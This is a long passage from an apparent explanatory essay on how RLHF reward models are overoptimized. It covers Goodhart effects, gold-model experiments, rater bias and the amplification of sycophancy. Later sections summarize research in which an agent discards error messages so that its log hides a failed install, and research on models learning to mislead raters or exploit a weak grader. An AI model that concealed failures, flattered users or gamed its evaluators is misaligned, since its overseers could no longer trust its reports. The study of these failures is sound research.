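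Very little dependence is needed, as one of their footnotes shows. Let quality be normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but for answers within one standard deviation of the average it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has no heavy tails. Selecting the top third of answers by proxy score gives an average quality of about 0.74. Selecting the top 3% gives only about 0.31, because most of the highest scores now belong to mediocre answers that got lucky. (The footnote says that average quality goes to 0 under extreme selection. It should be 1, because the winners then come from the upper edge of the mediocre range, but the fall along the way is real.)

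El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that stricter selection can even drive average quality down without limit. In their example, the error again averages zero at every level of quality and has the same variance throughout, but its tails are thickest for the worst candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation in which the error isn't random. A recommendation algorithm learns from a user whose stated preferences drift toward whatever the user has already seen. The measure used to choose the algorithm's settings is correct except that it underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting achieved a goal value of 56,539, but the setting that scored highest on the measure achieved a goal value of only 986. They don't offer this as strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that one wrong assumption about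 people can produce the heavy-tailed errors they warn about in their theory.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimizing a measure can break its link with the goal. Gao and colleagues use this scheme to interpret the gold-model curves.

Regressional Goodhart is the case where the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say it can't be avoided, since any inexact measure will overstate the goal where the measure is highest. This is compatible with the advice to use Bayes' rule, which corrects the expected gold reward but doesn't remove the noise.

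Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the relationship was always more complicated than the model of it, as when a straight line fits well over the observed range but badly beyond it. Sometimes the relationship itself changes, as the one between height and wind speed does above a certain layer of the atmosphere. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. It learns to reward length and keeps doing so after longer answers have stopped being better. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and considers extremal effects harder to anticipate.

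In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but the intervention bypasses the reason for the correlation. If informative answers tend to be long, length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. The usual example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. For a language model, this would mean actively manipulating the proxy. Gao and colleagues say that their experiments don't capture this because their models weren't capable enough, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that are. Their 2022 paper studied policies with at most 6 billion parameters.

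They connect the first two kinds to the coefficients of the fitted curves. The amount by which the proxy score's growth per unit of d exceeds α measures regressional Goodhart. The β term they attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart. Take the earlier best-of-n illustration with α = 1 and β = 0.2, and suppose the proxy score grows by 1.25 for each unit of d, so that noise takes 20% of the promise:

| d | Proxy score | Lost to noise | Lost to the β term | Gold score |
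|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 3.20 | 0.80 |

At first noise is the larger loss, but only the β term grows fast enough to turn the gold score down.

This mapping is an interpretation, because no experiment removed one kind of error while keeping the other. When Leo Gao summarized the paper in a forum post, a commenter doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly. The reply conceded that only noise satisfying the paper's assumptions separates cleanly and that the rest is "a bit blurry". The fall still needs an explanation other than independent, well-behaved noise.

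### What more labels can fix

Statisticians divide error into variance and bias. Variance is the part that would change if we collected the labels again, and it shrinks as we collect more labels. Bias is the part that would stay the same every time.

Suppose raters compare a polished wrong answer with a plain correct one, and 60% of them prefer the wrong one. The correct answer has about a 15% chance of winning the majority by luck in 25 comparisons, and practically no chance in 1,000. The reward model will learn to score the wrong answer about 0.41 higher, which is the log odds of 60 to 40. Asking more raters makes this estimate more exact, so P gets closer to H, which still differs from T.

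The noisy labels that Aouad and colleagues tested add variance, because the answer with the higher gold score was still more likely to win any comparison. Repeating the comparisons therefore recovers the gold ranking. But if most raters make the same mistake about a pair, repeating the comparison will still rank that pair wrongly.

The extrapolation errors behind the β term are a different matter, because fresh comparisons of the policy's new answers can reduce them. Gao and colleagues calculate what this should achieve in reinforcement learning if the policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each:

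R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Compared with a single round, this adds βd log k to the gold score. In the illustration with α = 1 and β = 0.5, four rounds would raise the gold score at d ≈ 2.7 from 1.36 to about 3.2. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. Fresh labels don't change the α term, so they don't reduce regressional Goodhart, and they don't correct a mistake that the raters share.

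Shared mistakes also cannot fit the noise formula, which assumes that the error H − T is independent of T. When an answer is either right or wrong, raters can only overrate a wrong answer or underrate a right one, so the error depends on T. Any overrated answers that optimization finds will therefore be wrong.

### Did measurement narrow Goodhart's law?

Strathern's version of Goodhart's law applies to any measure that becomes a target. The gold-model experiments narrow it to one measure, the proxy, and one standard, the gold score.

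The people who measured the proxy–gold gap don't claim that nothing else matters. In his forum post, leogao says that the mismatch between labels and human intent "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment" (the problem of giving a system an objective that matches what people want). A reply in the discussion lists three gaps in RLHF. The reward model becomes less valid on unfamiliar answers, it doesn't capture its training data perfectly, and the data may not reflect what people intend, for instance when an answer only looks good to them. Measuring against a fixed gold model leaves out the last gap.

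Others also keep the two problems apart. In his textbook, Lambert separates the "technical notion" of over-optimization, which researchers plot against KL divergence, from the broader observation that too much RLHF can make models worse. He puts the broader problem first and asks how far optimizing for the judgments of paid raters can serve the people who use the model. Kwa and colleagues name both human biases and insufficient data as reasons a learned reward is wrong, and their theorems on heavy tails hold whatever the source of the error.

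Aouad and colleagues come closest to excluding the problem by definition. They chose to model the gold reward as encoding human preferences, so their model has no term for people preferring the wrong answer. None of these authors claims that a sufficiently accurate reward model would solve the problem, though someone who saw only the curves might conclude that it would.

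## Why can't a gold model reveal misled raters?

The gold-model curves, whatever their shape, can't show whether raters were misled, because of how the experiment is designed. The gold model labels the comparisons that train the proxy, as raters do in ordinary RLHF, and its scores for the optimized policy's answers also determine whether optimization helped.

Both jobs have a place in the identity that splits the proxy's overstatement in two:

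P − T = (P − H) + (H − T)

The gold score G replaces both H, as the source of labels, and T, as the standard of success. The second term therefore becomes G − G, which is zero for every possible answer. If the gold score falls during training, the cause must lie in the first term. The second term would still be zero with a larger gold model or ten times as many comparisons.

On a more modest reading, G stands in only for the raters, and T is not part of the experiment. H − T can then take any value, but nobody has measured it. On either reading, careful raters and gullible ones could produce the same curves.

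This is the main limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the mismatch between labels and intent as a second source of overoptimization, but their curves measure only the first, the gap between the proxy and gold models. They mention a possible remedy for the mismatch, recursive reward modeling, in which people judge answers with help from AI systems trained in a similar way.

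### Two worlds with the same curve

How much could the missing measurement matter? Suppose that a rater's approval of an answer is its true quality plus its appeal A, meaning whatever makes the answer attractive without making it better, such as polish or a confident tone. The proxy is this approval plus independent noise:

H = T + A

P = H + noise

All of these quantities follow normal distributions with mean zero over the starting policy's answers. T has variance 1 and A has variance 4, so appeal has twice the standard deviation of quality. In world 1, appeal and quality are unrelated, so their covariance is zero. In world 2, worse answers tend to be more appealing, and the covariance is −1.6 (a correlation of −0.8). This might happen on hard questions if the correct answers come with caveats and the wrong ones are simple and confidently worded.

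The variance of H is Var(T) + Var(A) + 2Cov(T,A), which is 5 in world 1 and 1.8 in world 2. Let the noise variance be a quarter of that, 1.25 and 0.45. The variance of P is then 6.25 and 2.25, so its standard deviation is 2.5 in world 1 and 1.5 in world 2.

Now draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.766, so the winner's proxy score averages 1.766 standard deviations of P. Any other quantity X rises in proportion to its covariance with P:

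average of X for the winner = 1.766 × Cov(X, P) / SD(P)

For approval, Cov(H, P) equals Var(H) because the noise is independent. The winner's average H is 1.766 × 5/2.5 = 3.53 in world 1 and 1.766 × 1.8/1.5 = 2.12 in world 2. Gao and colleagues rescale their gold scores to unit variance. Doing the same here, by dividing by the standard deviation of H (2.24 in world 1 and 1.34 in world 2), gives 1.58 in both worlds. For true quality, Cov(T, P) is Var(T) + Cov(T, A), which is 1 in world 1 and −0.6 in world 2.

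| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cov(T,A) | 0 | −1.6 |
| Variance of H | 5 | 1.8 |
| Noise variance | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| Proxy score at n = 16, in standard deviations of H | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Gold score (gold = H), in standard deviations of H | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| True quality, in standard deviations of T | +0.71 | −0.71 |

A researcher who uses H as the gold score would see the usual 20% loss to noise in both worlds, even though the answers have improved in one and worsened by the same amount in the other.

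After rescaling, P and H have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so a researcher can't use those two scores to tell the worlds apart, whether n is 16 or any other number. The scores can also match without rescaling. If Var(A) in world 2 were 7.2 and the noise variance 1.25, the raw scores would match those of world 1 exactly, and true quality would still fall, by 0.42.

True quality falls when Cov(T, P) is negative, which means when

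Cov(T,A) < −Var(T)

When Var(T) = 1, the dividing line is a covariance of −1, where approval rises and quality doesn't change. The magnitude of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the condition also requires appeal to vary more than quality does.

This condition is demanding because it requires raters comparing two of the starting policy's answers to pick the worse one more often than the better one. In world 1 they pick the better answer in 65% of pairs, and in world 2 in only 35%. For tasks where an answer is simply right or wrong, raters would have to approve wrong answers more often than right ones. It is hard to imagine raters doing that badly across a whole task such as summarizing Reddit posts, but easier to imagine it for a narrower set of cases, such as questions too difficult for the time allowed. Training can also do damage when the condition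 doesn't hold overall. The normal model assumes one fixed relationship between appeal and quality, but training can push a real policy toward the kind of answer for which that relationship is worst.

World 1 has the problem too. Rising appeal adds 2.83 to the overstatement there, and proxy noise adds 0.88. The rater–truth gap therefore accounts for about three quarters of the total overstatement, even though the answers are improving.

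A better reward model can also raise the gold score while making the answers worse. If we remove all the noise, so that P equals H, the gold score at n = 16 rises from 1.58 to 1.77 in both worlds. True quality rises from +0.71 to +0.79 in world 1 but falls from −0.71 to −0.79 in world 2.

A small set of expert-labeled pairs is enough to tell the worlds apart. If raters judge 100 pairs in which experts have already established the better answer, they will choose that answer about 65 times in world 1 and about 35 times in world 2.

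### But the gold model learned from people

Human error may still be present in the experiment through the gold model, G. Gao and colleagues took G from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which fitted it to the choices of about 40 contractors. If those contractors tended to overrate confident nonsense, G probably does too.

The gold model G has probably inherited some of its raters' errors, but the experiment counts those errors as quality. A policy that exploits one gets a higher gold score, so the plot shows the policy improving. Only departures from G count as failures, even when the proxy is right and G is wrong.

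The training labels are known to depart from the intended standard in at least one way. Ouyang and colleagues note that their criteria can conflict, for example when a user asks for something harmful. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training labels, but were asked to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The priorities differed because teaching a model when to refuse involves design decisions that Ouyang and colleagues left for later. Because the gold model, G, comes from the training labels, it would tend to reward a policy in the later experiment for becoming more obliging at the expense of truth.

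Ouyang and colleagues also point out that their labelers did not write the prompts. A labeler had to guess what the user wanted from the prompt alone, and could guess wrong. H can therefore differ from T even when the labeler is careful and unbiased.

G also predicts the contractors' choices imperfectly. In a test with the labelers split into five groups, reward models of this kind correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by a held-out group. Labelers agreed with one another at about the same rate (72.6%), so much of the prediction error reflects ordinary disagreement among them. Some may still be systematic error in the reward model. Because the gold model and the proxies are all GPT-3 models, they may share a mistake about what people like, and a shared mistake cancels in P − G.

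Besides asking labelers for their preferences, Ouyang and colleagues tested the original InstructGPT models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Most of the trained models, though not the smallest, gave truthful and informative answers somewhat more often than GPT-3 did. This is evidence that approval and truth moved in the same direction there, more like world 1 than world 2. A gold model trained on the same labels can't provide that check, because its score is the only standard available.

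### People as the gold standard

Replacing G with real raters removes any doubt about how well a model imitates them. Stiennon and colleagues had already done this in 2020, when they tested increasingly heavy optimization. They report that "true preferences" fall off compared to the prediction, where "true" means that the preferences came from labelers and not from the reward model. The experiment measures P − H directly, which no gold model can do, but it never measures T separately.

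The earlier summarization project in which raters and researchers disagreed shows how badly using labelers as the gold standard can mislead. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 60,000 human comparisons to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The model did very well by that standard, since labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

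Ziegler and colleagues called the result worrisome. When they examined the model's summaries, they found that it had copied 71% of the sentences for Reddit and 98% for news whole from the source text. A rule that returns the first three sentences of the source did even better with the labelers, beating the human-written summaries 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% for news.

The first of the researchers' two explanations mostly excuses the labelers. Their instructions told them to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each type themselves and found the copying model accurate in 26 of one type and 29 of the other. A model trained on human-written summaries was accurate in 8 and 19. Judged by accuracy, human feedback had greatly improved the summaries.

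However, this doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the labelers weren't judging what the researchers meant by quality. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quick, so a labeler who mainly checks for copying can work faster. The researchers found the copying by counting copied sentences and reading the output, which are both measurements independent of the labelers' scores. They had called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who trained it. Success then shows that the model fits the labelers' judgments, and training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how they work.

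Agreement from new raters doesn't rule out mistakes that most people would make. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the first. That is good evidence that the model hadn't merely learned the habits of 40 particular contractors. But a second group working under the same time limits and instructions will tend to take the same shortcuts.

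### Simulated raters with known flaws

Synthetic experiments can still reveal misled raters. The problem is having only two scores, a proxy and whatever supplies its labels. An experimenter who builds the raters can also build a third score that the raters don't control.

Ziegler and colleagues came close to this design in 2019. To test their method, they replaced human labelers with a classifier trained to recognize positive Amazon reviews, and always chose the story continuation it rated most positive. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices produced a policy that the classifier scored nearly as highly as one trained directly on its score. This part of the study was a gold-model experiment, three years before the better-known one. They then asked human labelers to compare a policy trained on 5,000 human choices with one trained using the classifier, and the labelers preferred the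 output of the first in 77% of cases. This comparison showed that the classifier was a poor measure of how happy a story was, which its own scores could not have revealed.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, went further and deliberately added errors to their simulated raters' choices. They built a pool of 13 raters by prompting commercial language models in different ways, then randomly reversed a quarter of the pool's choices to produce the training labels. They judged the trained policies with the same pool, without the reversals. The training labels therefore differed from the evaluation standard by an amount the researchers had chosen.

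When real crowdworkers both supplied the training labels and judged the results, policies improved up to a point and then got worse as their reward model scores kept rising. The flawed pool reproduced this rise and fall. A single GPT-4 prompt, which gave much more consistent labels, did not, and a developer relying on it would have believed that optimization could go on for much longer. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels contribute to overoptimization by making the reward model worse. The effect was strongest with both the random reversals and the varied pool, but it also seemed to appear with the reversals alone.

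Random reversals, though, make the raters less reliable without making them favor any kind of answer, so the rater–truth gap in this experiment has variance but no bias. The judges shared the biases that the pool did have. Simulated raters and crowdworkers both tended to choose longer answers and answers with lists. Training made the answers longer. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and choosing the best of 16 raised the average to 570. Asked for the five most common causes of stress, the starting model named them in one sentence, while the trained model wrote a numbered list with an explanation of each. Many readers would call the list a better answer, but a judge that favors length would have preferred it anyway, so the win rate doesn't show how much of the gain was real. Dubois and colleagues ask whether the gains came from facts and reasoning or from style.

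Checking the simulation against people doesn't settle the question, because the people shared its preference. Rankings of methods in the simulation and the human pipeline had a correlation of 0.98, which is strong evidence that the simulation tracks H. In one of the few mismatches, the crowdworkers rated a trained model with 7 billion parameters slightly above ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues didn't believe the trained model was substantially better and attributed the result mainly to length, since they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short.

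The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues provides the missing measure of T, because its full test suite is separate from the two-test reward that imitates their raters. The two-test reward's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of the human raters, nearly as high as the correlation between one human rater and another (0.63). The full test suite had a correlation of only 0.49 with the human raters, so the flawed reward matched human judgments better than the measure of truth did. In a setup like this, if a policy learns to pass easy tests with wrong programs, P rises without a matching rise in T, and researchers can detect this before any person looks at the code. Wen and colleagues also measured H with real people.

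This works for the flaw the designers put in. The two-test rule ignores comments, layout and length, so training against it creates no pressure to exploit a reader's weakness for tidy code. If that weakness matters in practice, the simulation won't show it, just as the AlpacaFarm judges missed any excess length. The method also needs a task with a trustworthy T, and people mostly use RLHF on tasks that lack one.

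The two worlds have the same limitation. They show that quality falls when Cov(T,A) drops below −Var(T), but the value of −1.6 was an assumption. A simulation can work out the consequences of a given rater error, but the size and direction of that error have to come from observing people, as Wen and colleagues did when they counted the tests their raters wrote.

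## How does rater bias become model behavior?

A slight preference among raters can become something a model does most of the time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens for sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. They trace the effect from raters' choices to the learned reward, and then from the reward to the policy. The second step is simpler and applies to any behavior, so this section starts there.

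### Reweighting the starting model's answers

The ideal outcome of RLHF with a KL penalty is exponential tilting of the starting policy π₀:

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(s·r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and s is the tilt strength (written β by Shapira and colleagues), which grows as the KL penalty weakens. Z is the average of e^(s·r) over the starting policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealized form, training makes some of the starting policy's answers more common and others rarer, but adds no new ones.

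Let g be any feature of an answer, equal to 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. The average of g under the tilted policy is E[g·e^(s·r)]/Z, where E is an average over the starting policy. Subtracting the original average, E[g], leaves a covariance:

change in g = Cov(g, e^(s·r)) / Z

A feature therefore becomes more common exactly when it is overrepresented among highly weighted answers, even if it isn't the reason for their reward. If agreeing answers happened to be longer and the reward model scored only length, agreement would still become more common.

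For a feature that answers either have or lack, let p be the share of starting answers that have it. Let m₁ be the average weight e^(s·r) among those answers and m₀ the average among the rest. Then

change in g = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 30% of the starting model's answers agree with it while 70% correct it. Agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0. At s = 1 the weights are 2.718 and 1, so Z is 0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7, or 1.515. The change is 0.21 × 1.718 / 1.515, or 0.238, so agreement rises from 30% to about 54%. It reaches 76% at s = 2 and 90% at s = 3, because each unit increase in s multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.718. The KL divergence at s = 3 is 0.78 nats, far below the 10-nat limit in OpenAI's rule of thumb for summarization.

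Best-of-n sampling works in much the same way. If u is an answer's rank by reward, from 0 to 1, the change in g is n·Cov(g, uⁿ⁻¹). In the example, the best of four answers agrees with the user unless all four are corrections, which has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of happening, so agreement rises to 76%.

### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Differences between learned rewards estimate the log odds of raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues apply this to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Let q be the probability that a rater chooses the agreeing answer. Their measure of rater bias is

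B = the average of log[q / (1 − q)] over mixed pairs

They prove that if a single score per answer can reproduce all the raters' choice probabilities, the learned reward favors agreement on average exactly when B is positive. The reward gap equals B. The example's gap of 1 corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. If they chose it only 60% of the time, the gap would be 0.41, and agreement would rise from 30% to 39% at s = 1, 59% at s = 3 and 76% at s = 5. A weaker bias can therefore have as large an effect if training goes further.

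The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any set of scores, so the failure comes entirely from H − T rather than P − H. Checking that raters agree with one another doesn't remove a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases that come from shared working conditions.

B averages log odds, not percentages. Suppose nine in ten of the agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the tenth is crude flattery and wins 1%. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs, yet B is −0.09, because the flattery's strongly negative log odds outweigh the slightly positive log odds of the other nine. Very weak optimization would reduce agreement slightly. Stronger optimization removes the flattery and favors the other agreeing answers, which still score above corrections,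 and at s = 1 agreement has risen from 30% to 37%. The sign of B therefore reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when optimization is weak, and the formal result linking B to the policy's behavior has the same limit.

Real preferences may not fit a single score per answer. Raters might prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. For such cases, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result:

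reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the actual and predicted probabilities must lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and the average error is 2 percentage points, B must exceed 0.22 to guarantee that the reward favors agreement. A 60–40 bias is enough. With an average error of 5 points, the bias would have to be about 64–36. Below the threshold the sign can be wrong, and they construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.316 but the reward slightly favors correction.

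Raters may favor answers that agree with the user because agreement seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but didn't test it. If they are right, hiring separate labelers, as Ouyang and colleagues did, would reduce the bias.

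### When agreement doesn't rise

In these results, the effect of RLHF on sycophancy depends on the comparison data, so they don't imply that RLHF always increases it, despite the paper's title. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rightly interprets them this way. For example, if corrections earn a reward of 1 and agreement earns 0, tilting reduces agreement from 30% to 14% at s = 1 and to 2% at s = 3.

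A few corrections with unusually high rewards can also reverse the effect. In the last column below, agreeing answers still get a reward of 1 and most corrections still get 0, but one correction in a hundred gets 3.

| Tilt strength | Agreement when all corrections earn 0 | Agreement when 1 correction in 100 earns 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 49% |
| 2 | 76% | 39% |
| 3 | 90% | 9% |

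At high tilt, the rare corrections outweigh everything else because weights grow exponentially with reward. A comparison of average rewards would instead predict rising agreement, since corrections in the last column have an average reward of only 0.03.

Agreement also barely changes if the starting model almost always or almost never agrees with the user, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a model confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from amplification, but this holds only for moderate optimization. If one answer in a thousand agrees with the user, and agreement again earns 1 more than correction, s = 3 raises the share to just 2%. Raising s to 7 brings it to 52%, at a distance of about 2.9 nats, provided that training samples the rare answers often enough to reinforce them.

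### Which answers do public reward models favor?

Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user signals a belief. In some prompts the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. For example, if a user thinks that muscle turns into fat without exercise, an agreeing answer confirms this and a correction explains that it can't happen. The researchers scored all 128 answers with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

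On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user received a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. The share was similar for all three reward models and was no lower for the larger ones. It was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer.

The researchers then divided the prompts by which kind of answer had received a higher reward, and applied best-of-n sampling to a different model. As n grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts where they had received the higher reward and less common on the others. A result of this kind follows from the best-of-n identity if the reward gap persists among the new model's top-scoring answers. The new finding is that a gap measured on answers one model was instructed to give largely carries over to another model's ordinary answers.

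They also compared that second model with a version trained by PPO, which gave sycophantic answers more often across the full set of prompts. This result comes from only one trained model. Most prompts could still favor correction, since the overall change depends on the size of each gap and how much the starting model varies, as well as the number of prompts.

The 30–40% figure is uncertain, partly because instructions to support the user may also make answers warmer or more assertive, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no false belief. For example, one of three that the researchers sampled at random is a question about the model's favorite color. The experiments include no new rater choices, so they test how reward affects behavior, while the account of how biased labels affect reward relies on the theorems.

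### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can approve bad work even if they don't favor answers that agree with them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes raters who judge sensibly but with incomplete information, such as a user who reads an agent's log without seeing what happened on the machine. The rater uses the log to form a belief about what probably happened, then judges the work by its expected value under that belief. This expected value is H, and T is the value of what the agent actually did. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF favors the policy with the highest average H.

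The overestimation error is H − T when that is positive and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is T − H when that is positive and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy increases the average overestimation error and gets a higher average H.
- Overjustification: the policy reduces the average underestimation error but has a lower average T.

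They prove that if the policy RLHF favors isn't truly the best, and RLHF rates it above the best policy, the favored policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the best one. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The favored policy has a higher H and a lower T than the best policy, so its H − T is larger. Since H − T equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, the favored policy must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both.

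In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its chips. In one version, CUDA installs successfully half the time. The driver alone is worth 1 point, and the driver with CUDA is worth 11. If CUDA fails to install, the total is −4 when the log shows the failure and −5 when the agent hides it. The agent can hide a failure by adding a command that discards error messages, which makes the log look as if the agent had stopped after the driver. A rater who thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or hidden a failure values that log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5.

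| Policy | True value (T) | Rater's estimate (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF favors hiding errors. Moderate suspicion from the rater doesn't prevent this, because a failure shown in the log already scores −4. RLHF stops favoring hiding only when the rater, seeing a log with no errors, is more than 83% sure that a failure was hidden. When Lang and colleagues ran the training with a simulated rater, the agent switched policies exactly at the threshold the theory predicted.

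In the overjustification example, the agent installs Python and may then try to install NumPy, a numerical library, again with an even chance of success. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5 and a failure is worth −1. A success with a long log is worth 4 because the rater doesn't want to read the log. By default, the log shows only errors, so success looks the same as not trying. If the rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means success, a quiet installation attempt has a T of 2 but an H of −0.25. An attempt with the long log has a T and an H of 1.5, so RLHF favors it. Once the rater's estimate passes 30%, RLHF favors skipping NumPy, because the rater gives the agent enough credit for a possible success, so more trust doesn't lead to the best policy either.

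These comparisons are with the best possible policy, not with the policy before training. An agent that hides CUDA errors still delivers more than one that stops after installing the driver, so the theorem doesn't show that training made the policy worse.

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four of their test cases, while the informed version found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the algorithm can't learn from the rater's comparisons how they value each. Outside toy cases, nobody knows a rater's beliefs so precisely. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explores a simpler way to describe a belief,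 as a list of features the rater thinks the behavior had.

Showing raters more can also shift the problem to what they still can't see. *RLHS* (2025) gives an example with language models as shopping assistants. A model trained on customers' immediate feedback misled them about product features. Another model was trained on feedback that reflected some hindsight, but the hindsight didn't cover every product on offer. When asked for the most affordable dishwasher with adjustable racks, this model recommended one for $950 and left out the other two options. The simulated customer chose it because no alternative was presented.

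### Convincing answers without a model of the rater

Lang and colleagues call hidden errors deceptive under a definition that requires only systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Other researchers also require intention. The agent in the CUDA example could hardly meet that requirement, because it is a table of values for seven states and four actions, and nothing in the table represents a rater.

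Best-of-n sampling shows this even more plainly because it leaves the model unchanged. If raters readily approve certain wrong answers, the selected answers will include more of them. Reinforcement learning does change the model, but the same reweighting alone can make convincing errors more common. So a rise in such errors is not evidence that the model has learned anything about raters.

The stronger claim is that a model represents its grader and chooses its behavior according to what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls this reward-seeking and treats it as a matter of degree that can vary with context. For example, a model may do it on coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary chat. Behavior alone usually doesn't reveal it, because a model that tries to do what its developer wants will typically behave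 the same way. Researchers can instead change what the model believes about the grader, then see whether the model does what the developer wants or what it now believes the grader rewards.

In the second-largest-number task, researchers could tell the model in every trial that the user needs a program that works on all inputs. In half the trials they would add that the grader runs two simple tests, and in the other half that it runs 34 thorough ones. If selection alone produced the flawed programs, this information should make little difference. If the model writes flawed programs mainly when it is told the grader is weaker, it is using information about the grader. The evidence would be stronger if the effect extended to graders unlike any in training, because familiar cues could also trigger habits learned in training.

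Catching a model giving a wrong answer when it can give the right one wouldn't be enough. The starting model in the 30% example corrects the user most of the time, but selection still makes agreement its usual answer.

Selection alone favors mistakes that the training raters miss, so a new kind of check has a fair chance of catching them. But a model that represents its grader could adjust to the new check as soon as it had information about the check.

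## Does RLHF teach models to mislead raters?

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether ordinary training makes convincing errors more common. They trained models on two tasks with checkable answers, paid people to judge the models' answers from before and after training, and found that people approved more of the wrong answers after training. Three other researchers later reviewed the code and concluded that flaws in the training setup probably caused much of the effect.

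Wen and colleagues call the effect U-Sophistry, with U for "unintended". They contrast it with I-Sophistry, in which researchers deliberately induce misleading behavior to study it. In earlier studies of that kind, researchers had prompted a model to deceive people, fine-tuned one to write vulnerable code when a trigger appeared, or trained one on rewards built to encourage flattery. To count as unintended, the behavior has to come from innocuous rewards, training data and prompts. Wen and colleagues claimed to meet that condition with "a standard RLHF pipeline", and much of the later dispute is over the word "standard".

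### Two tasks and three rewards

The question-answering task, QuALITY, uses questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues gave the model two options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it, but T depends only on the choice. The programming task was APPS, where T comes from the benchmark's full test suite.

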